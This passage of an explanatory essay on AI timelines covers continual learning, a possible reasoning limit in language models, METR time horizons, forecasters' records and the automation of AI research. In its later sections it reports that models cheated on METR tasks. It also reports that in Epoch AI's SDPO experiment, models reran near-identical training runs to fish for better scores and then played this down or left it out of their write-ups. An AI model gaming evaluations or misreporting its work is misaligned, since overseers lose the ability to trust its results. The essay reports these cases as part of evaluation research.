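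The calculation shows that the notes would fit, but it doesn't show whether they would work. Patel's analogy also underrates the models, because its students are beginners. A pretrained model is more like a professional saxophonist who joins a new band and would benefit greatly from a few pages about the band's habits. So notes should work well when a job combines familiar skills with local facts, and poorly when the skill itself is new.

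The replies also disagree about how much of a job is written down. In 2025 Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, called Patel's complaint a systems problem and argued that models could adapt quickly if users gave them everything relevant. Its own archive was an estimated 500,000 tokens, small enough to fit in an existing model's context window, though the writer had never tried it. When Amodei said that coding agents do well without learning on the job, Patel objected that code is unusual because it records so much of what a worker needs to know. Amodei replied that a model that reads the code into its context learns at once what might take a new engineer six months. Patel's point still seems right for jobs that leave fewer records, although making a podcast leaves some too. An agent could compare every raw recording with the final cut and might work out preferences that the host has never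 stated.

Greenblatt's more direct answer was that people seem to learn at work mainly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but Greenblatt saw these as differences of degree that were already shrinking. He thought simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough for Patel's podcast tasks.

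Patel reasonably counters by asking why companies pay for practice environments that teach models to use particular office programs if the models will soon learn on the job. Amodei answered that developers want variety, so that the model generalises to programs it hasn't practised. The studies of transfer found that this happens to some extent, but unevenly.

### Can a model learn to learn by imitation?

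*You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that a model won't pick up the ability to learn by imitating people who were learning as they wrote, even though much of the text in pretraining comes from such people. For example, a transformer might watch the whole process of a program learning an Atari game by changing its weights over a million steps, and learn to predict the program's moves. If the transformer's developer then froze its weights, the transformer could only go on imitating the learner by reproducing the effect of a million weight changes in its temporary activations.

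A commenter offered *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents* as a counterexample. In that paper, a model trained on another program's learning history seemed to improve faster than the program had. Byrnes replied that the graph showed only 31 episodes of the program's history, and that the model had probably trained on many more. Someone who watches a friend take 20 tries to beat a video game boss may then beat it in two because they have learned the boss's weak point, without having learned how to learn. The commenter conceded the point about the graph. Byrnes suggested that a better test would be to cut the history short while the program is still mediocre and see whether the model goes on to surpass it. The commenter also cited OmniRL, which trained on randomly generated worlds and adapted to unfamiliar tasks but didn't outperform decent programs trained specifically for them.

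Byrnes claims more broadly that real understanding has to be in the weights. In the comments on *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes imagines training a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail on hard questions that go beyond the books. Eigenvectors make no sense without matrix multiplication, which makes no sense without matrices. A student has weeks to get used to each idea, but the model has to make sense of all of them again for every token it writes, within a fixed number of layers. Its own notes don't help, because it has to read those from scratch too.

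The best reply is that writing lets a model build up an idea in stages. Later passes can start from a conclusion the model has already written down, as in the ball-and-cups problem. A model could explain matrices to itself in words that its early layers process easily, and reinforcement learning could reward explanations that worked. The commenter who made this argument agreed that current models are bad at it.

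Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem supports the reply in principle, since a model with enough written steps can carry out any learning procedure. Byrnes accepts this but doubts that a real model would come to understand anything that way. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents provide some practical evidence against him too, since they used other agents' partial results and so could clearly build on new material in their context. But they had already learned the underlying concepts in pretraining. The linear algebra experiment would be a much better test, and nobody had run it when Byrnes proposed it.

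### Howard and the "Bear Case"

*Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs* collects remarks from a March 2026 podcast in which Howard, a pioneer of language models, said that models combine known ideas well but fail outside their training data. Howard let a model type about 90% of new code, but several times a day saw one go from incredibly clever to "worse than stupid". Howard compared this to a curve fitted to points on a graph, which can shoot off in any direction beyond the last point. Howard also cited a C compiler that Claude wrote in Rust. It repeated a design choice from LLVM, a well-known compiler project, that LLVM's creator, Chris Lattner, now considers a mistake.

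The compiler is good evidence of borrowing. The everyday failures are harder to interpret, because Howard can call any failure "outside the data" afterward. One commenter found that a model's failures usually came from missing context, and that it did far better after a long, careful briefing. But the commenter also found that models were bad at collecting that context themselves, which is a serious handicap in a new job. Another pointed out that people also struggle outside what they know. Scientists usually move into unfamiliar areas in small steps, learning from each before taking the next. If that is right, much of Howard's complaint is about continual learning.

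*A Bear Case*, a forum post from March 2025, made the bolder prediction that no known way of improving LLMs would lead to AGI. It predicted that reinforcement learning would produce reliable tools for fixed tasks but would not generalise much beyond fields where answers are easy to check. It also predicted that longer chains of thought would not solve mathematics, and said that if they did, its other predictions might be invalid.

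The proofs of 2026 nearly trigger that exception. They fall short because OpenAI's system failed on most of the open problems it received, but they far exceed what the post led readers to expect. The post's better surviving argument, about agency, is that LLMs lose track of a task once it becomes too complicated to describe in terms of patterns they had learned before starting it. The Navier–Stokes agents stayed on track for days, which counts against this, though staff redirected them and the problem came from a mature field.

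### What companies have deployed

Deployed systems mostly learn from saved text. ChatGPT and Claude save memories between conversations, and coding agents read instruction files that they or their users maintain. Some companies also update their models' weights. Cursor has trained its coding model, Composer, on real use, with new versions as often as every five hours. These updates improve one model that all users share, but they don't give each user an assistant that remembers their work.

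Models also learn from one release to the next. Users complain about a fault, the developer changes the training, and the next model has the fault less often. Anything people publish may also enter the next round of pretraining. What a model learns in private sessions, such as one host's preferences about pauses, doesn't carry over to later models unless the company using it lets the developer train on those sessions.

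Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. In February 2026 Amodei, also of Anthropic, saw a good chance of a solution within a year or two, but thought existing methods might be enough without one. Patel's August 2026 essay still describes continual learning as a future development.

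A company could use the podcast job to compare learning from notes with learning through weight updates. After a month's work, it would give the same new episodes to three copies of the agent: a fresh one, one with the month's notes, and one whose weights had changed every night. If the notes brought most of the improvement, Patel's worry would matter much less for jobs like this one. If only the nightly training helped, longer contexts would be a poor substitute for it.

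## How a fundamental limit would lengthen timelines

If language models can't build expertise in an unfamiliar field, even with more scale and better tools, researchers will have to find a missing idea before anyone can build AGI. How much this should lengthen a forecast depends on how likely the limit is and how long the idea would take to find and use.

### Averaging over two cases

Let *p* be the probability that the present approach lacks an ability that AGI needs and that neither scale nor tools can supply. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is 60% without such a limit and 15% with it. The overall chance is then

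0.6(1 − *p*) + 0.15*p*

The chance of AGI by 2030 is then 37.5% if *p* is 0.5 and 55.5% if *p* is 0.1. In 2024 eggsyntax raised the odds that LLMs would be enough for original AI research from 65% to 80%. That corresponds roughly to lowering *p* from 0.35 to 0.2, which would raise the chance of AGI by 2030 from 44% to 51%.

The median date for AGI can move by years. Suppose, again for illustration, that the chance of AGI by the end of 2040 is 90% without a limit and 50% with one. AGI is then more likely than not by 2030 if *p* is 0.1, but not until about 2034 if *p* is 0.5.

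Someone with a low *p* can still have long timelines. They might be sure that LLMs can reason about anything but expect a shortage of chips or electricity to delay AGI, so they would replace the 60% with a lower number.

### What a test result should change

Suppose testers give a new model a set of invented worlds unlike anything its developer prepared it for. If the limit is real, the model has a 20% chance of passing, and if it isn't, an 80% chance. For someone who starts at *p* = 0.5, Bayes' rule gives the new value after a pass:

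*p* = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2

Now suppose the developer has trained the model on thousands of similar worlds. This practice helps a model with the limit more than one without it, which would probably have passed anyway. The chances of passing, again with illustrative numbers, might be 70% for a model with the limit and 90% for one without it.

| Result | New value of *p* | Chance of AGI by 2030 |
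|---|---|---|
| Passes without practice | 0.20 | 51% |
| Passes after practice | 0.44 | 40% |
| Fails without practice | 0.80 | 24% |
| Fails after practice | 0.75 | 26% |

A pass after practice hardly moves the forecast from its starting 37.5%, because a limited model would usually have passed too. A failure after practice lowers the forecast almost as much as a failure without it. So sceptics and believers can reasonably react differently to GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 if they guess differently about how OpenAI trained it. Passes on several similar tests also shouldn't count as independent evidence, since the same practice could explain them all.

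### Waiting for a new idea

The 15% has to account for both the time researchers need to find the idea and the time developers then need to turn it into a system large enough to matter. Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten) that both periods could be short.

Alexander compares AI systems to species with common ancestors. If LLMs have a fundamental limit, developers would have to go back to an earlier ancestor and build from there, but it is unclear how far back. AGI will very likely use neural networks, and probably deep learning, which trains networks with many layers. Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of LLMs, thinks the first AGIs may use deep learning without being LLMs. Gary Marcus expects them to combine ideas from deep learning with something else.

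Alexander estimates the first wait using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted *t* years will probably last about *t* more. In a common mathematical form of the law, the chance that it ends within the next *s* years is *s*/(*t* + *s*). The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of an equally important advance within three years is 3/12, or 25%. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a 25% chance of an advance of that size within about five years. Many people who think LLMs will be enough for AGI expect it to take about as long.

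The second wait was the five years between the transformer's invention and ChatGPT. Alexander says most of this time went into scaling up, which companies have now done, so a laboratory that believed in a new method could give it enormous computing power almost at once.

The same formula gives the chance of AGI by the end of 2030, four years from now, for different lengths of the second wait:

| Time from idea to AGI | If the idea must match the transformer | If it must match deep learning |
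|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 20% |
| One year | 25% | 16% |
| Two years | 18% | 11% |
| Five years | 0% | 0% |

The illustrative 15% is therefore near the middle of the range. Using the highest figure, 31%, would raise the overall chance at *p* = 0.5 from 37.5% to 45%.

All of these figures are probably too high in one respect, because they give the chance of any advance as important as the transformer, even one that might make better video or cheaper chatbots without supplying the missing ability. Lindy's Law is also a crude tool for a handful of events picked in hindsight. Alexander's own list of landmarks has a 43-year gap, from 1967 to 2010. He answers the related worry that the easy discoveries are gone by pointing out that the number of researchers has grown at an unprecedented rate.

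A short wait has a recent precedent. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 barely moved for four years, then rose sharply once developers trained models to write long chains of thought. But that training used reinforcement learning, which researchers had known about for decades.

Commenters on Astral Codex Ten mostly proposed continual learning as the missing idea. One, who like Byrnes thought that imitation couldn't supply it, saw little reason for companies to build it at full scale while they replace their models every couple of months. Another expected companies to search hard for the missing idea only once scaling stopped working. If these commenters are right, nobody has tried very hard yet, and the idea could be easier to find than the lack of success so far suggests.

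Alexander also argues that forecasters can extrapolate the present trend even if LLMs won't reach AGI. He expects that when scaling stalls, laboratories will spend a few confused months trying ideas they already have, one will work, and progress will continue at the old rate. This assumes the laboratories would notice the stall. If the missing ability matters mainly in new domains, they might spend years using computing power to make their models better at mathematics and code, while every measure they chart keeps improving.

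### How METR measures the trend

The chart that forecasters extrapolate most often shows METR's time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI agent then tries each task six times. From its results, METR fits a logistic curve, which amounts to

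probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *b* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon. For example, if *b* is 1 and *h* is eight hours, the agent succeeds at 50% of eight-hour tasks, 67% of four-hour tasks and 80% of two-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is two hours.

An agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day of anyone's job. METR times people who are new to each project, as a freelancer would be, and someone who knew the project would often be much faster. The tasks have clear instructions, and a program can score the results. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

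By May 2026, the tasks were almost too short to measure the best models, and METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks were that long. In June, cheating made horizons even harder to measure. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

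In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with tasks that take people much longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is now about a human working week and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

At that rate, going from 40 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours would take 5.6 doublings, or 20 months, until mid-2028. Reaching three working years would take less than six months more. An exponential forecast therefore depends much less on where the threshold is set than on whether the trend continues.

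The doubling time seems reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. However, a systematic error in the human times could make individual horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3.

However, multiplying a task's length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of two to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This helps explain the early growth in horizons but not the more recent growth, because outside that range difficulty rises fairly steadily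 with the logarithm of time.

### Would a limit show up?

A trend can look smooth until models get close to a limit. Suppose that mastering something new is essential in 5% of day-long tasks, 30% of week-long tasks and 60% of month-long tasks, and that models can't do it. However good they became at everything else, they could finish at most 40% of month-long tasks. Their 50% horizon would pass a week and then stall somewhere short of a month, and a chart that ended at a week might show little sign of the coming slowdown.

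The 80% horizon would stall before the 50% horizon, at the length where a fifth of tasks need the missing ability, so a widening gap between the two would be an early warning of the limit. METR says the two horizons have followed very similar trends, which is mild evidence against a limit close ahead.

METR's chart may be evidence only about the kinds of task METR uses. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* points out that many of the longer tasks came from cybersecurity contests and machine learning, which developers deliberately train for. At the time, only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered most, so one or two extra successes could noticeably raise a model's horizon. The author worries that the chart measures what companies are already working on and is therefore a poor guide to anything else, but doesn't accuse anyone of training for the chart.

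GPT-5's results may show the same problem. Its horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retries can help with the mixed third. For the tasks it always failed, it seems more likely that GPT-5 lacked the necessary abilities, though later models have presumably acquired many of them, since horizons have kept growing.

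METR's November update also covered tasks that call for judgement, on which models did much worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations that models designed useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Neither task is quite a new domain, since much has been written about philosophy and AI evaluation. The failures show that METR's time-horizon curve doesn't describe all intellectual work, but they could come from weak training signals as easily as from a permanent limit.

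The gap may be large in ordinary research as well. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates of METR horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the METR-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful because the METR-based estimates are extrapolations from an index of benchmark scores.

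A constant 33-fold gap would only cause a delay of about five doublings of the horizon, or 18 months at the current rate. Naam reports, though, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations would predict. A limit would have this effect if it mattered more in real research than in tidy tasks, but so would OpenAI's staff giving the models harder work as they improved. Four months is a short time in which to tell these explanations apart.

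### How the forecasters' dates have moved

The best-documented forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group. In its first scenario, *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) depicted superhuman AI arriving in 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later.

Since then, the group has forecast several milestones. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is one that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a higher bar than the usual definition of AGI.

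| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the most likely year for AGI |
| January 2026 | Automated coder: median of late 2029 (Daniel Kokotajlo) or early 2032 (Eli Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder: median of mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: 50% chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: likely in 2027; top-expert-dominating AI: 35–65% chance before 2028 |

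AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives faster growth in time horizons as one reason for the April change. Another was that Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one.

That threshold is largely a guess. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say it isn't clear what horizon an automated coder needs, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. So they added two methods, based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubled programmers' speed, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would mean a 20-fold speed-up. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That again gives a date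 of mid-2028.

The AI Futures Project was encouraged that all three methods gave similar dates. But all three extrapolate from the kind of work that AI already does well, so if AI has a fundamental limit on unfamiliar work, all three dates could be too early.

The forecasters allow for such surprises, mostly by judgement. Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%, partly because of "unknown unknowns". If an unforeseen limit would cut the 70% to 15%, Halstead's adjustment implies a *p* of about 0.2. Lifland had adjusted an earlier model by more, moving its median from December 2028 to 2030, and still thought in August that this had been wise. Three months later, Lifland joined the forecast for 2027.

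Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, attribute the November change mainly to evidence that AI had begun to speed up its own development at Anthropic. Their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by then at less than 4%. The evidence came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. The group assumed in its new dates that nobody would deliberately slow development. It published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors.

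Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting. He also reports that Dwarkesh Patel, whose worries about continual learning made him more cautious than many, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

François Chollet also brought his AGI forecast forward after GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, saying that progress was twice as fast as he had expected, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). The article doesn't give a year for his forecast. Chollet has long argued that scaled-up LLMs lack something essential, so his change of mind is more informative than an optimist's would be.

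The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years. Hassabis has suggested testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. A system that passed would clearly have the ability that sceptics doubt, so his forecast leaves little room for a lasting limit. In November, Digg reported that fellow co-founder Shane Legg gave what he calls "Minimal AGI" a 65% chance before 2028.

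Researchers were much more doubtful in the March 2025 survey from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% doubted that scaling would lead to AGI. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) lists diminishing returns from hardware and a shortage of good training data among the reasons. Setting *p* = 0.76 would cut the illustrative chance of AGI by 2030 to 26%. But the 76% is a share of respondents, not a probability, and it concerns scaling alone. The survey also predates nearly all the evidence from unsolved problems and unfamiliar games.

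### Whose forecasts have held up

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

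Todd mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% in September. He did better on METR's 80% time horizon. Most forecasters expected it to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but models reached that in April, and his forecast of six hours looked on track.

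The least accurate forecasts were about unsolved problems. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted such progress in July 2025, Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations came 14 months later.

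Todd's explanation for his mistake is directly relevant to *p*. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. That expectation is a version of the hypothesis that models can't reason beyond their training, and it turned out to be wrong in mathematics.

Forecasters haven't always underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median predictions for that year's benchmarks were mostly close. For FrontierMath, the median was 40% and the result was 40.7%, so the large surprise on that benchmark came in 2026. The main exception was a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 62% and models scored 82%.

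The AI Futures Project has also graded its own predictions. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. By August they put it at 70–90%. The scenario, which many people had dismissed as hype, overestimated the pace of progress, but its error was smaller than that of most other forecasts, which underestimated it.

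This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume an imminent slowdown. It is weaker evidence about reasoning in new domains, because most of the questions were about benchmarks and revenue. Developers work hard to improve both, and a model could do very well on them while lacking an ability that AGI needs.

### If AI stays uneven

The calculation with *p* covers only whether AGI arrives, but an AI with a serious limit could still transform much of the work people do. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten asked why it would matter if AI needed ten more years to master a few odd tasks when it already did everything else better than people. Someone could consistently expect mass job losses by 2030 and AGI in 2045.

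How far this could go depends partly on how the limited AI learns. Another commenter imagined an agent that learns on the job but needs 100 times as much practice as a person. An office would have to show it a task 500 to 1,000 times instead of five to ten, and correct a bad habit 200 times. No small business would accept that. But a developer could provide that much training for a job that a million people do, because it would need to train only one agent and then copy it. Routine and well-documented jobs would therefore change first, and people would keep the ones that differ from one employer to the next.

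So far, Todd has seen no large effects from AI on employment or economic output. He reports that AI nevertheless assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4% most forecasters had expected. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026.

Commenters disagreed about what role people would have alongside an AI with uneven abilities. One compared people to working dogs, still useful for a few things. Another thought that if human experts remained better at the hardest problems in their own specialities, society would need many people in training to produce the next experts. A third accepted that a limited AI might automate 90% of intellectual labour, but argued that it couldn't improve itself without human supervision. Whether that is true depends on how much of AI research requires the ability the AI lacks.

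## AI doing AI research: what a reasoning limit would slow

The shortest timelines depend on a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI and the improved systems do the next round of research. An AI that reasons poorly about unfamiliar things might still do most of the work in a laboratory. Whether it could sustain the loop depends on which tasks it would leave to people and how much those tasks would slow the rest.

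### The steps of a research project

Suppose a researcher notices that reinforcement learning wastes problems that a model fails on every attempt. The researcher decides that this is worth a month's work, and guesses that the model could learn from its failures if it first worked out where each one went wrong. The researcher then designs an experiment, choosing which model to train, what to compare it with and how many times to repeat each run. Someone writes the code and keeps the training runs going. Finally, the researcher judges the results. A one-point gain over the old method may be luck, and a real gain on a small model may vanish on a large one.

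Writing the code and running the experiment are mostly familiar work even when the method is new, because crashed processors and badly formatted data look much the same in every project. Choosing a question and judging a result are more likely to need reasoning in an unfamiliar domain. A researcher can't look up whether a question nobody has asked is worth a month of work, or check a strange result from a new method against the method's track record. Forming a hypothesis falls in between, since many good hypotheses apply a known technique to a new problem.

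Epoch AI has made a more detailed list of over sixty tasks in six categories, and rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) used the same six categories (decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate) to classify the text that coding agents wrote for the company's researchers. Output grew in every category between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of it. That share understates the agents' part in planning, because a plan can take far less text than the code that implements it. But OpenAI also reports that people set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

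The researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

### How people become the bottleneck

Let *f* be the share of research work that AI can do, measured by the time people would spend on it, and let *s* be how many times faster than people the AI does it. Then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If a project needs 100 hours of human work and AI can do 90 of those hours 100 times faster, those 90 hours shrink to 0.9. People still need 10 hours for the rest, so the project takes 10.9 hours and the speed-up is 9.2. If AI can do only 60 of the hours, the project takes 40.6 hours and the speed-up is 2.5. Making the AI even faster would hardly help, because an infinitely fast one would give a speed-up of only 10 in the first case and 2.5 in the second.

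A reasoning limit would lower *f*, but the effect could be modest if unfamiliar reasoning takes up little of a researcher's time. If a permanent limit affected only a tenth of the work, *f* would be 0.9, and a laboratory could still do nearly a decade of research in a year.

The formula leaves out the time people spend checking the AI's work. Suppose checking takes them a fifth as long as doing the work themselves. In the first case, people would spend 18 hours checking on top of their own 10, and the speed-up would drop from 9.2 to 3.5. An AI that often exaggerates its results needs this checking, so it can be much less useful than its share of the work suggests.

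Computing power is a second bottleneck. Suppose a project spends 10% of its time on human decisions, 30% waiting for experiments to run and 60% on work that AI does 100 times faster. With AI, the whole project runs about 2.5 times as fast as it did before. If AI also made the decisions instantly, that figure would rise to 3.3. If the laboratory instead halved the waiting by doubling its chips, it would rise to 3.9. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

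The two bottlenecks interact, because a researcher with good judgement runs fewer pointless experiments. If a reasoning limit left an AI with poor judgement, a laboratory would need more computing power as well as more human time to make the same progress.

### When the loop accelerates

When AI helps improve AI, research keeps accelerating only if AI's contribution grows faster than the difficulty of finding further improvements. That difficulty tends to grow because the easy improvements usually come first.

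Let efficiency mean how much AI work a laboratory gets from a fixed set of chips, and let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency doubles the research done per month. The next doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last one, so it takes 2^(1/*r*)/2 times as long.

Progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1, meaning each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles efficiency. If *r* is 2 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, the next takes 8.5 and the one after that 6. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes 12 months. If *r* is 0.5, the doublings take 12, 24 and 48 months.

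Nobody knows *r* with confidence. Ho and Whitfill argue in an essay for Epoch AI that the debate about such an explosion rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve them.

A reasoning limit could stop the acceleration even if *r* is high, because people would always have to do some of the work. The table combines the two formulas to give the months per doubling for *r* = 2. It assumes that AI starts at human speed on the work it can do and gets faster in proportion to efficiency, and that chip supply causes no delays.

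| Doubling of efficiency | AI can do all the work | AI can do 90% | AI can do 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 | 12.5 | 14.0 |
| Second | 8.5 | 10.0 | 14.7 |
| Third | 6.0 | 8.8 | 17.2 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 8.6 | 21.7 |
| Fifth | 3.0 | 9.5 | 29.0 |
| Sixth | 2.1 | 11.5 | 39.7 |

In a laboratory where 90% of the work is automated, progress accelerates for four doublings and then slows. During the first two doublings, an observer would struggle to tell this laboratory from a fully automated one, so a measured acceleration today is weak evidence that progress will keep accelerating. The partly automated laboratory still completes six doublings in about five years, compared with three years for full automation and 24 for people working alone.

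A limit could also break the loop by lowering *r*. If models can only recombine known ideas, they may use up the best combinations, after which each doubling of effort achieves less. *r* could start at 2, fall below 1, and stay there until someone has an idea as productive as the transformer, which would give models new combinations to try. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* also warns that progress could either slow down or speed up as laboratories automate more of their research.

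### Rediscovering a training method

The most direct test of whether AI can supply new ideas comes from Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which models had to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), trains a model to teach itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper. Each got 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access. They had to do the whole project themselves, from the first idea to the final analysis.

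On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after adjusting for how much the method slowed training and leaving out improvements that didn't count. The method also seemed to copy older ones that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also reported better results than their methods justified. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of five identical runs will beat the average by about 1.2 points, so a useless method can look like a good one. Both models recognized this in their private reasoning, where Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own out.

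SDPO is a demanding standard, because Epoch AI picked a method that had already succeeded. Many human researchers would also fail to match it on the same budget. But models still fell short when they knew the answer. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out before the write-up was finished, and had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra achieved the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without crediting it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several experiments went badly. Fable 5 also failed to produce a full solution when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper.

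So the low scores can't all come from a lack of ideas. A model that can't get a published method to work has trouble with execution, or with persisting when early results disappoint. These problems may be easier to fix than an inability to invent anything, but until then they would slow research just as much. Contamination of newer models also limits how long the test can be used, since Epoch AI will need a new paper for nearly every generation of models.

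### Two unpublished papers

A gain over a baseline is easy to measure, but much research starts with a vague question and no agreed score. To test AI agents on this kind of work, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control those personas. The other was about models that make predictions from tables of data, and how to detect when new data differs from what the models were prepared for.

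An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and additional credit for graphics processors. It could use the web, delegate work to copies of itself and ask AI reviewers for criticism. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's two papers as they would any conference submission. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

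The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, and one repaired four rented machines that kept crashing because of a missing directory. The people running the test fixed one bug in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite. Before the test, most of the collaborators surveyed had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve.

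The agents' ideas were also better than the scores suggest. Both reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early approaches, but the agents went wrong later. In the project on personas, the agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring, but after five hours it settled on the first of its three methods because a quick test had gone fairly well. In the other project, the agent tried several signals from inside the model. When they failed on small tests, it concluded that no such signal would help, which Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called "a huge leap".

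The agent's own reviewer had made much the same objection, that the failure of six hand-designed statistics didn't rule out all others. Across the two projects, the agents' own reviewers never recommended acceptance. An outside AI reviewer did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. They answered fundamental criticisms by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They also finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

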